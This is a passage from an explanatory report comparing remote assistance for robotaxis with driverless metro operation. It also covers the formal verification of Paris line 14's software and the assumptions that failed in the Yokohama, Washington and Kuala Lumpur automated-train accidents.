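The two services look much more alike in the lower rows than in the upper ones. Both replace the driver's presence with a remote voice, which is a poor substitute when a passenger doesn't answer. A taxi driver could turn round and wake a sleeping passenger, but the Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door.

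The upper rows cover situations in which a driver's quick judgement prevents crashes. In these situations, a driverless car has to perceive and judge nearly everything that a metro is built to keep out. Remote staff cannot do this for the car, because most crashes would happen before they could respond.

### Remote assistance

In *remote assistance*, people at a distance advise or direct an automated vehicle when it cannot resolve a situation. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, which may include a possible path around an obstacle, and the next available assistant replies.

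The companies described these arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published them in 2026. Waymo wrote that an assistant typically takes seconds to answer, that the car can reject the answer, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. An assistant therefore has less authority than a metro controller, who must give permission before a train can restart after an obstacle alarm. The assistant also has less time and sees less of the surrounding traffic system.

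Most of the companies that replied do not let remote staff drive. Tesla does, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Metro operators keep a similar option for recovering a failed train, also at restricted speed.

It is harder to find out how much the cars depend on this help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often interventions occur, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That shows a change in the causes of remote interactions, but the interactions could be just as frequent. California's count of Waymo's stops for remote assistance is more useful, though it leaves out requests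 that were resolved without the car stopping.

The senator's report also criticised delays in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad, where about half of its assistants work. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but much less to an assistant who takes several seconds to read and answer a question, provided that the car handles every urgent decision itself.

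Wrong advice may be a bigger problem than late advice. The report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the advice, but it failed to detect the mistake. A metro's door interlock gives firmer protection because it checks whether the doors are physically closed, and a controller's wrong advice cannot make the train move if they are open.

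### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

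In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to fetch the rest. Waymo cautioned that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. At a hearing three weeks before the filing, the company had declined to give numbers because they were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

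The cars could still cross junctions where the signals were dark, and did so more than 7,000 times that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but there were too few people to answer their requests for help. If *N* cars each send *r* requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant *s* hours, then *Nrs* assistants are busy on average. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About seven assistants can handle that. If every car starts to send 20 requests an hour, the fleet needs about 133. With fewer assistants, the queue grows until so many cars are stuck waiting that few are left to send new requests.

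A company can share a small group of assistants among thousands of cars because the cars usually get into difficulty at different times. In a blackout, many need help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and had not adapted them to the size of the fleet. It has since added an alarm for surges in requests and a way to tell cars about a blackout so that they ask less often.

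Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also forced San Francisco's BART trains and Muni light rail to reduce service. A halted metro train blocks only its own railway, but Waymo told the hearing that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Its filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand.

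A more dangerous stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on major roads, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the news site Ifeng. The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of AI failures, lists 100 or more. The Ifeng article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made each car stop where it was. Other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and the emergency button and the phone on the back-seat screen did not bring effective help. Police reported no injuries.

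Baidu had still not published the precise cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), so the account of the lost connection may be incomplete. But the rear-end crashes show why stopping is a weaker safe state on a road. Unlike a stopped train, which has a protected stretch of track behind it, a stopped car relies on the next driver to notice it, and on a fast road that driver may have little reason to expect it.

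A driverless car that loses its connection is usually meant to pull over before it stops. Motional and Nuro both told the senator that their cars move to a safe state in that case, and Motional described a controlled stop suited to the road. Pulling over is better than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car has to find a suitable place without outside help. If a whole city's network fails, hundreds of cars may have to do this at the same time.

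Governments have begun to treat this as a safety requirement. A mandatory Chinese standard, whose draft was finished in June 2026, would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with onboard systems. China suspended new robotaxi authorisations after the Wuhan incident and resumed them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Baidu's service returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. In the United States, a federal lawmaker proposed standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that she wants remote assistance itself to be regulated (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

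### Is there always a human in charge?

Nunes suggested in 2018 that every safety-critical system has real-time human oversight. This is true of metros and robotaxis if oversight means that someone on duty can step in, but not if it means that someone watches each vehicle closely enough to prevent a crash. A controller could not calculate braking distances many times a second for every train on a line, and Waymo's assistants look at a car only when it sends them a request.

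The claim also depends on what counts as the system. An airbag is safety-critical and fires without anyone's approval, and automatic train protection also applies the brakes without waiting for a person. Nunes presumably meant whole transport services, which also have to deal with fires, lost passengers and broken doors. The claim has held up well for such services. In both San Francisco and Wuhan, service broke down quickly when the people supporting it were too few or out of reach.

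A system with human help can still be automated, but human oversight does not by itself make it safe. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the useful question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. British railway guidance treats trains and controllers the same way. It applies the safety target to the whole system and leaves the operator to show that the combination is at least as safe as a system with drivers.

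### Trains outside the fence

A few railways have tried to remove the driver, or most of the driver's work, on lines they could not fence off completely. The best-known is the mining company Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in Western Australia, which switched to driverless trains in 2018. Controllers in Perth, more than 1,500 km from the mines, supervise them. The company upgraded the public level crossings and installed cameras there and on the locomotives.

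Rio Tinto also had an advantage that no metro has, because its trains carry ore instead of passengers. The railway has no platform doors to check and nobody to rescue from a tunnel, and a broken-down train can wait for a repair crew. Long braking distances remain a problem at crossings, but a driver could seldom have stopped in time either. The savings were also unusual. Undark reported that automation was worth the cost because changing crews in the middle of the outback was so expensive.

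Main lines that carry passengers have kept more people involved. In 2018 France was planning "drone trains" that drivers would control remotely. The main-line system described in Rail Engineer keeps a driver in the cab. When automatic driving is unavailable, the driver can follow instructions on a screen, obey ordinary lineside signals, or proceed slowly by sight. Signallers need displays that show which method each train is using, because a misunderstanding between them and the driver is a new risk.

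In 2026, European researchers were still studying automatic driving at grade 2, with a driver in the cab. For Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), they ran simulations in which drivers and traffic controllers worked together, and surveyed passengers across Europe about whether they would accept automatic driving of this kind.

Even with better obstacle detection, there would still be reason to keep staff on such trains. Gerard McFadden, engineering director of Govia Thameslink Railway in England, told Undark that a breakdown could leave 1,300 or 1,700 people waiting for someone to arrive. He thought it far better to have a person on the train already.

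## What was proved about the software of Paris line 14, and what was not?

On an unattended train, nobody on board can notice if the protection software sets a limit in the wrong place. So before Paris line 14 opened in 1998, engineers used *formal verification* to prove mathematically that the safety-critical part of its software met its specification. The project, known as Météor, became the standard example of formal verification in transport. But the proof covered only part of the control system, and people had to check the rest in other ways.

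### The bugs that tests missed

RATP, which operates the Paris metro, turned to proof after a bad experience with testing. In 1988 a computer system called SACEM began helping drivers control trains on line A of the RER, the region's express railway. It raised the line's capacity by almost 20%, according to Valancogne (2012), and was RATP's first train control system to rely on software for safety.

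*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that engineers had finished validating SACEM when track trials showed unsafe behaviour. A few software experts then derived a mathematical description of what the software did from its code, and tried to prove that it was safe. They found ten unsafe bugs that testing had missed, according to *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014). RATP fixed the bugs, and Bonvoisin, who headed the division responsible for reliability and safety, reported no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

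Tests cover only the situations that someone chooses to try. *Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) points out that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none. Railway engineers divide track into sections called blocks, each of which may hold only one train at a time. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical trains on a line of 100 blocks, even ignoring speeds and faulty sensors, and a test team can try only a tiny fraction of them.

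One of the SACEM experts was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the *B method*, a way of writing software in which engineers prove each step from specification to code. In 1993 RATP began funding an industrial version of the method's tools, called Atelier B. It then required its supplier, Matra Transport International (now part of Siemens), to use the method for line 14's protection software.

### From requirements to code

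Line 14 had three kinds of safety computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track and one on each automated train. The section computers set each train's limit. Matra developed the software for these computers in four main steps:

1. Engineers wrote down in ordinary language what the whole system had to do, then what the software on each kind of computer had to do.
2. They turned the software requirements into an abstract model in B, which states what each function must achieve but not how.
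3. They refined this model, adding detail until they had a concrete model made only of instructions that a computer can carry out.
4. A tool translated the concrete model into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

The proofs are part of the second and third steps. They show that the abstract model is consistent with its own safety rules, and that each more detailed version does what the previous one specified.

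### A proof about two trains

Suppose, for example, a line has numbered blocks, and the variables *p* and *q* store the block numbers of two trains. The requirement that the two trains never hold the same block becomes *p* ≠ *q*. This is an *invariant*, a statement that must be true at the start and stay true after every operation.

A careless engineer might write the operation "move the first train forward" as *p* := *p* + 1. Atelier B would then generate a *proof obligation*, a small theorem that someone has to prove before the model is acceptable:

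- If *p* ≠ *q*, then *p* + 1 ≠ *q*.

This is false. If the first train is in block 3 and the second in block 4, the move puts them both in block 4. Nobody had to think of testing that case, because the attempt to prove the theorem leads straight to it. The engineer can fix the operation by letting the train move only when the next block is free, which changes the obligation:

- If *p* ≠ *q* and *p* + 1 ≠ *q*, then *p* + 1 ≠ *q*.

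This is true for any *p* and *q*. If the trains start in different blocks and the second train has a similar rule, they will still be in different blocks after any number of moves. The proof is the same for a line of ten blocks or ten thousand.

Refinement adds the details of the program. The program might store a table, *occ*, with "true" or "false" for each block. The engineer links the table to the abstract model with another invariant: *occ*(*b*) is true exactly when *b* = *p* or *b* = *q*. The program can now look up *occ*(*p* + 1) and let the first train move if it is false. It then has to mark the new block as occupied and the old one as free. If the programmer forgot to mark the new block, the second train could enter it. But the table would no longer match the trains' positions, so one of the proof obligations would be false and nobody could prove it.

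The abstract model must differ enough from the algorithm for the proof to be meaningful. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues from ClearSy, the company that supplies Atelier B, explain that they make the specification very different from the algorithm because otherwise they would prove only that they had copied the algorithm correctly.

The example also depends on a requirement that is easy to state exactly, unlike a rule for recognising pedestrians.

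### The size of the proof

Matra's engineers published the results in *Météor* (Behm, Benoît and colleagues, 1999). They wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The models generated 27,800 proof obligations. The standard tool proved 81% of these automatically, and a version customised for the project proved 92%. The engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively, by guiding the tool through the argument.

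Behm and colleagues reported that neither later tests nor the first months of service revealed a bug in the proved software. Because of the proofs, Matra no longer ran the usual tests of each small unit of the program and of how the units fitted together. It kept the functional tests, which check what the finished software does.

Tools and people can make mistakes in proofs too. Engineers often speed up the tool by giving it extra mathematical rules, and a false rule could let it "prove" a false lemma. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical onboard protection program for which engineers added 3,000 rules. The tool could prove 85% of them, and people had to prove the rest by hand. ClearSy had also not formally developed Atelier B itself. But an unsafe program would get through only if the tool wrongly accepted the lemma that would have exposed the error.

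### What RATP found when it checked

RATP ran its own validation, using different methods, rather than rely on Matra's proof. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes this work. RATP's engineers listed what the software must always do and must never do, built their own models of its functions, and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. During development they made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions for three applications.

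Matra's report that nobody found a bug and RATP's list of 110 anomalies may both be right, because Matra was referring to the period after the proof was complete, whereas RATP counted anomalies throughout development. In some cases, the program may also have matched a specification that was itself wrong. RATP had the safety-critical anomalies corrected before the final version. The anomalies help explain the word "almost" in a 1998 comment by Claude Hennebert, a manager at RATP, that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

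Line 14's good record cannot show how much the proof achieved by itself, because the same software also went through thousands of independent tests and a very critical reading of its specifications, which is more checking than customers do on most software projects.

### The vital coded processor

A correct program can still produce a wrong result if the compiler translates it incorrectly or the processor malfunctions while running it. To catch such faults, Matra ran the software on a *vital coded processor*, which attaches a check code to each safety-critical value.

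In simplified form, the computer stores a variable's value *x* as *Ax* + *s*, where *A* is a fixed number and *s* is the variable's signature. Dividing the stored number by *A* should leave the signature as the remainder. Suppose *A* is 97 and the computer adds 5, with signature 11, to 3, with signature 20. It stores them as 496 and 311, which add up to 807. Dividing 807 by 97 gives 8, the right answer, with a remainder of 31, the sum of the two signatures.

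If the processor subtracts by mistake, it gets 185, which leaves a remainder of 88. If an electrical fault changes 807 to 806, the remainder is 30. If the processor fetches the wrong variable, the remainder contains the wrong signature. Real systems use a far larger *A*, because a random error has roughly a one-in-*A* chance of leaving the right remainder. They also add a number that changes every cycle, so the check fails if the computer uses an old value.

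A separate tool computes the expected signatures in advance from the source code, without using the compiler. If the signatures differ from these while the train is running, the equipment cuts off the outputs that allow the train to move, and it stops. A compiler error, like a broken chip, can therefore cause a delay instead of a dangerous command.

The B proof checks the program against its specification, and the coded processor checks the running computer against the Ada source code. Neither covers the translation from B to Ada, so a mistake there could go undetected by both. The final form of B is simple enough to translate directly, which reduces this risk, and RATP's tests of the finished software provided another check.

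### Were the requirements right?

Neither the proof nor the coded processor could show that the requirements were right. People had to check that the abstract model matched the meaning of the ordinary-language requirements, and Behm and colleagues called this the most important step. If someone had left a dangerous situation out of the requirements, Matra could have proved every lemma and still built an unsafe system.

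In the two-train example, *p* and *q* are only numbers in a computer's memory. If a sensor misses the second train, *q* may be wrong, and *p* ≠ *q* can remain true while the trains collide. RATP's engineers looked for such mismatches, and some of the properties they tested compared the state of the simulated track with the positions the software had calculated.

Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, gives an example from outside the railways, a model of an algorithm for analysing grammar. Its developers had proved the model completely, but running it on examples with Leuschel's tool ProB showed that a wrong symbol had made the starting assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, including false statements, so the proof was worthless. An engineer told Leuschel that every formal model that nobody had run in this way contained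 errors, proved or not.

Writing requirements in mathematics can help people find mistakes before they try to prove anything, because they have to settle questions that a sentence can leave vague. Dmitrieva's presentation gives a small example from a later Paris system. The specification required the train to start with cab A as the front, but the code set cab B. Dmitrieva did not call this dangerous, but an engineer reading only the specification or only the code could easily have missed it.

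### Track data and other software

Matra kept the program separate from the data about the line, such as the position of each block and the length of the trains. It could therefore prove the program correct for any data that met certain conditions. Somebody then had to check that line 14's data met those conditions and matched the real tunnel. A wrong gradient, for instance, could make a proved program underestimate the distance a train needs to stop.

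Boulanger and Gallardo give a figure of 150,000 lines of Ada for the program and data together, which suggests that tens of thousands of lines were data. RATP checked the data by recreating the track description from the data in the computers and comparing the result with the original. This check alone revealed "a great many errors".

The separation probably helps explain why the software stayed the same for so long. RATP extended line 14 in 2003 and 2007, but Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed to be modified. An extension changes the track, so it mainly requires new data. The proof carries over to a longer line only if somebody checks the new data as carefully as the old.

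Engineers have since automated much of this work. According to Lecomte and colleagues, people used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, while also keeping up with changes. Once engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language, a computer can check the data in minutes. By 2016 RATP was using a tool of this kind on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. But a check against rules may not detect a wrong measurement if the value is plausible.

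The proof also did not cover software that was not safety-critical. In the typical onboard system that Lecomte and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 110,000 lines of such code by hand, more than twice the 45,000 lines of concrete B. Leaving this code unproved is reasonable if the protection layer can override everything else, but the proof of the protection software depends on that separation and on someone correctly deciding which functions are safety-critical.

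### Proving the whole system

A railway can be unsafe even if every computer on it meets its specification. For instance, the trackside computer may be designed for trains that report the position of their front, while the trains report the position of their middle. The system also includes brakes, sensors and the procedures that controllers follow. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that safety-critical software could "almost be considered as mastered", but that this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

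Engineers have tried to prove more of the system with Event-B, a relative of the B method that describes events anywhere in a system instead of instructions in a program. ClearSy used it between 2010 and 2012 to analyse a train control system that Thales was installing on New York's line 7, the Flushing line. According to Leuschel, ClearSy proved that trains would not collide, derail or go too fast. New York's trains have drivers, but protecting them is much the same problem as protecting driverless trains. RATP began a similar analysis of its own system in 2016, and by 2020 ClearSy was using the method for all the new automatic metro lines in Paris.

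These proofs also rest on assumptions, because a mathematician cannot prove that a brake will work in the rain or that a technician will follow a procedure. CLEARSY's *FLUSHING I System Level Formal Verification* describes a "book of assumptions" that comes with the proof. The railway's engineers have to confirm each assumption, and check them again if the system changes. The book is useful in itself because it lists what must remain true for the trains to be safe.

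### Proof after the software is finished

After Météor, RATP could no longer make suppliers use B, because European rules on public contracts required fair competition and, at the start of the 2000s, Alstom and Siemens were the only signalling suppliers that used the method. So RATP's tenders asked for B or another method that could prove as much. Some suppliers chose *semi-formal* methods, which use mathematical models to check designs and generate code but do not prove that the result is safe.

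RATP responded by paying for tools that could prove properties of software after a supplier had written it. From 2010 it did these proofs itself, using an approach called PERF. A translator turns the supplier's program into a mathematical model. RATP's engineers add the safety requirements and their assumptions about the railway, and a proof engine then tries to show that no input can violate the requirements. If it fails, it may produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to an unsafe result.

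In Dmitrieva's example, the computer must not command a set of points to move left or right while a train is standing on them. The formula for this fits on one line, but the assumptions about how trains approach and how signals behave are rather more complex, and a mistake in them could hide a real danger or produce a false alarm. PERF also doesn't cover low-level software, such as the code that connects a program to the hardware.

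According to Bonvoisin, each time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the ordinary validation phase had missed. The first uses included control systems for lines 5 and 13, which both had drivers. RATP fixed the bugs before the equipment entered service.

Bonvoisin did not say how many bugs there were or how likely they were to cause an accident. RATP also sells this kind of assessment to other railways, so it has an interest in showing that the method works. But the finding matches what happened with SACEM more than twenty years earlier, and suggests that suppliers can follow the accepted process for safety-critical software and still leave unsafe bugs in it. Railways that do not commission such a proof may have put similar bugs into service, though some of those bugs may never cause trouble.

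### How many driverless lines use proof?

There seems to be no published count of driverless lines with formally proved software, so the best available evidence is who supplied the equipment. Lecomte and colleagues name Alstom and Siemens as the two main developers of safety-critical software in B. According to UITP, at the end of 2018 Siemens had equipped 25% of the world's driverless metro length and Alstom 8%, about a third in total.

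This third is only a rough guide. Siemens may not have used B on every line, which would make the true share smaller. Thales, the largest supplier with 32%, has used formal proof on some projects, including signalling computers on four Paris lines, so the share with some kind of proof could be larger.

Other figures make B look much more common, but they include, or may include, metros with drivers. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, put Alstom and Siemens at 80% of the world metro market, which includes trains with drivers. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions a signalling system developed with B that runs on more than 100 metro lines. This is probably Alstom's Urbalis 400, which Lecomte and colleagues say covered 1,250 km by 2020. Most of that length must have had drivers, because UITP counted only 64 driverless lines in the world at the end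 of 2018, and Alstom's 8% share comes to about 82 km. A table in Lecomte and colleagues credits Atelier B with "100+ automatic metro lines", but "automatic" may include grade 2 lines, which have drivers.

The share of driverless track equipped by Siemens and Alstom has probably fallen since 2018, because most of the growth has been in China, where UITP found that only a few projects involved the established international suppliers. Chinese companies may also use formal proof. The latest academic survey, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on European work published in English, so it does not settle whether they do.

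Many lines could open without such a proof because the rules do not require one. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommended formal methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions but also accepted a process based entirely on testing. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some task about ten times faster. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since *Software is infrastructure* cites an estimate from a European railway project that the benefits would be about five times the costs, though this was a projection, not a measured saving.

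The early driverless lines in Kobe, Lille and Vancouver opened before Abrial introduced B in the late 1980s, so they could not have used it. The safety of driverless metros as a group is therefore not evidence for formal proof, and one could even question whether proof is necessary. The best argument for proof is the bugs in SACEM and the later Paris systems, which show that ordinary testing left real dangers behind.

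### Who reports the successes

Much of the praise for B comes from companies that sell it or products made with it. Behm and colleagues worked for Matra, and Lecomte, who co-wrote the 2026 history, works for ClearSy. Leuschel's estimate that about 30% of the world's communications-based train control systems use B also comes from ClearSy. The account by RATP's Bonvoisin is stronger evidence of whether line 14's software worked, because RATP had to run the trains, but RATP had also paid for the tools and promoted the method.

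Independent studies are scarce. Ferrari and ter Beek reviewed 328 papers on formal methods in railways and found that 41% relied on examples and 38% on experience reports. Only 1.5%, or about five papers, were full case studies. The review called for more case studies and controlled experiments. Without such studies, it is hard to say how much of a project's success came from the proof rather than from unusually careful engineers and a demanding customer.

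The proof that Behm and colleagues described in 1999 was about a program that Siemens has since replaced. According to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, the line's new automation system began carrying passengers on 26 February 2024. In June 2024, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* still celebrated more than 25 years of reliability and said that the line's software, initially developed with B, "continues to guarantee" its safety. Siemens tends to reuse its B models from one metro to the next, so parts of the original work may survive in the new software.

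## Which assumptions failed when automated trains crashed?

A proof about train control software starts from assumptions about wires, sensors and people, and a crash can reveal that one of those assumptions was false. Accidents in Yokohama, Washington, Kuala Lumpur and Osaka also help to show whether proving the software correct would have prevented them.

### A broken wire in Yokohama

On 1 June 2019, an unattended five-car train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 8:15 pm. It set off backwards, reached 25 km/h in about eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track, travelling about 25 metres in all. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), the crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, meaning they needed more than 30 days of treatment.

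Two wires running through the train told the motor controllers which way to drive. The controllers' specification covered all four combinations:

| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | What the motors do |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound, away from Shin-Sugita |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound, towards Shin-Sugita |
| Live | Live | Stop, as a protective measure |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the previous direction |

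The outbound wire had probably been touching the edge of a steel beam since the train was built. Vibration wore away its insulation, and less than an hour before the crash the wire short-circuited and broke. This had no visible effect at first because the train was already going outbound and the motors kept driving that way. At the far terminus the inbound wire came on as usual, and the train returned to Shin-Sugita. When the control system then ordered it outbound again, both wires were dead, so the motors kept to the previous direction, which was inbound.

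The station equipment would not let a train leave until it had confirmation of the new direction, which it received 16 seconds before the train moved. But the confirmation came from a different, working wire, which selected the end of the train that counted as the front. Safety required the motors to drive in the direction ordered, while the equipment checked only that the direction reported matched the order. That check was enough as long as the motors drove in the direction reported. With the other wire already broken, the two directions differed when the system ordered the train outbound again at Shin-Sugita.

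Several other devices could have stopped the train but did not:

- A circuit breaker on the wire's supply also fed the motor controllers, so it had a high rating, and the short circuit ended too soon to trip it. The board thought that a smaller breaker for the direction wires alone would very likely have cut the power and applied the emergency brake.
- A detector for backward movement compared the wheels' rotation with the direction command. With no command, it had nothing to compare. Its maker had designed it for trains that slip back when starting on a hill.
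- The protection equipment picked up its speed limit through an antenna at the outbound end of the train. That end was still in the section for departing trains, where the limit was 40 km/h. The antenna reached the overrun section, which had a much lower limit, only after the other end had hit the buffer.

The operator and the train's manufacturer had held 32 design review meetings, plus 31 more with the device makers. They studied the effects of breaks in some of the control wires, but not in the direction wires. The board found that they had started detailed design without agreeing who was responsible for overall safety. The operator thought the manufacturer was responsible, while the manufacturer thought each device maker was responsible for its own device. The manufacturer also could not see some of the devices' details because they were trade secrets.

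One of these reviews made the train less safe. In the original design, the confirmation came from the direction wires themselves, which would have revealed the break. The reviewers changed this because trains sometimes had to back up slightly to correct their position at a platform, and the confirmation would then not have matched the order.

The parts of the design had good records when used separately. The motor controller was a standard product for ordinary trains, and circuits in those trains normally withhold power unless a direction is set. The Seaside Line's older trains lacked this safeguard, but their controllers did not retain the previous direction. The new trains combined a controller that retained the previous direction with a circuit that supplied power even when no direction was set. According to papers that Japan's transport ministry prepared for an expert panel two weeks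 after the crash, a train with a broken direction wire would not have started on similar automated lines run by any of the country's six other operators.

Proving the motor controller's program correct would not have helped, because the specification required the controller to keep the previous direction. A proof about the whole train, like the one for New York's line 7, would have had a better chance of exposing the problem. To prove that the train moves only in the direction ordered, an engineer has to assume that the direction wires never break, and somebody then has to decide whether that assumption is believable. Ordinary hazard analysis, which works through the effects of each possible failure, could have found the problem without a proof. The board noted that manufacturers had not often done this analysis systematically for trains sold within Japan.

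In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) traced the fault to a motor control system modelled on those of trains with crews. The board would have expected a driver to notice the train going backwards and stop it, but nobody had given that job to a machine because it is such an obvious part of driving.

### An undetected train in Washington

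The collision near Washington's Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009 killed nine people. Both trains had drivers, so neither was running unattended. The driver of the struck train was operating it by hand and had stopped behind another train. The train that hit it was running automatically while its driver supervised, and that driver was among the dead, according to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The accident is relevant to driverless metros because unattended trains also depend on a system to detect the train ahead.

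Washington used track circuits to detect trains. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the control system treats a missing signal as a train. This design is cautious because a dead transmitter or a broken rail also makes the section seem occupied. But it assumes that only the transmitter can produce a valid signal. At Fort Totten, an unwanted oscillation in the circuit's electronics produced a signal that looked valid, so the section seemed empty while a train was standing in it.

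The train behind had also stopped. At 4:57:20 pm, the system raised that train's permitted speed from zero to 55 mph, and 48 seconds later the electrified rail lost power in the collision. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, which suggests that the driver saw the train ahead but had too little time to stop.

The circuit had wrongly shown the track as clear for five days, since workers replaced a component and increased the transmitter's power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track*. Drivers had not reported a problem, because the system also slows trains in normal service to keep them apart. Most trains presumably rolled through the section and were detected again on the other side, but this one stopped inside it.

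The transit authority had already received a warning in 2005, when another circuit failed to detect trains near Rosslyn station, leading to two near-collisions. Archived data later showed that this circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. Engineers then developed a better test and issued bulletins requiring it. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten crash knew about the test, which would have exposed the faulty circuit there.

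A proof that trains cannot collide would have done little good here, because it would have relied on the assumption that every track circuit detects every train. That assumption needs checking for as long as the equipment is in service, because electronics age and workers replace parts. The authority had a suitable check but did not carry it out.

A person driving the second train would have had the same permission to go 55 mph. Washington still turned off automatic driving after the crash and restored it only in 2024 and 2025, Fortune reported.

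### Driving by hand in Kuala Lumpur

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. On 24 May 2021, a train with a driver but no passengers collided in a tunnel with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) sets out the official findings, which the transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented.

One of the empty train's two onboard control units had failed at 6:26 pm. Staff took the passengers off, and the train headed for the depot on its backup unit. At 8:13 pm the backup failed too, and the train stopped in the tunnel, as its designers intended. Controllers then sent a driver to reset the units and drive the train south manually to a point where it could rejoin automatic control.

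The driver went north instead. Drivers in this situation have to report the numbers of the track sections they pass, which would have revealed the mistake. This driver did not report them, and the control centre did not ask for them. The minister said conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to identify.

Meanwhile, controllers had been holding the passenger train at the next station to the north. They released it after about 10 minutes without accurate confirmation that the empty train was back under automatic control, according to Malay Mail (2021). The trains collided at 8:33 pm, 20 minutes after the empty one had stopped safely.

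MalaysiaNow (2021) reported 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, which adds up to everyone on the passenger train. Mohsen reported that 64 passengers went to hospital, including six with serious injuries who needed intensive care. The two reports probably define a serious injury differently.

Manual driving was therefore a direct cause of the crash, but the driver's mistake would not have caused it without the controllers' decision. Equipment failure had made manual driving necessary. Wee called the failure of both units a coincidence. He may be right, but two units on the same train can also fail for a shared reason, and his explanation did not rule this out.

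This accident shows a limit of treating a stop as the safe state. A stopped train eventually has to move, and if its control units aren't working, staff have to move it with less automatic protection than usual. They rarely do this, so they get little practice, and they may get almost none on a line where the automatic system is very reliable.

Proving the onboard units' software correct would not have corrected a driver who went the wrong way, but engineers could have had equipment control more of the recovery procedure. Controllers cannot make a train leave a platform with a door unlocked, yet those in Kuala Lumpur could release a train towards another whose position they did not know. A rule in the control system could forbid this until the missing train's position is certain, and engineers could prove that the software always enforces the rule. The rule would lengthen delays, and staff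 would probably still need a way to override it when the equipment that locates trains has failed.

### Osaka and the claim of a clean record

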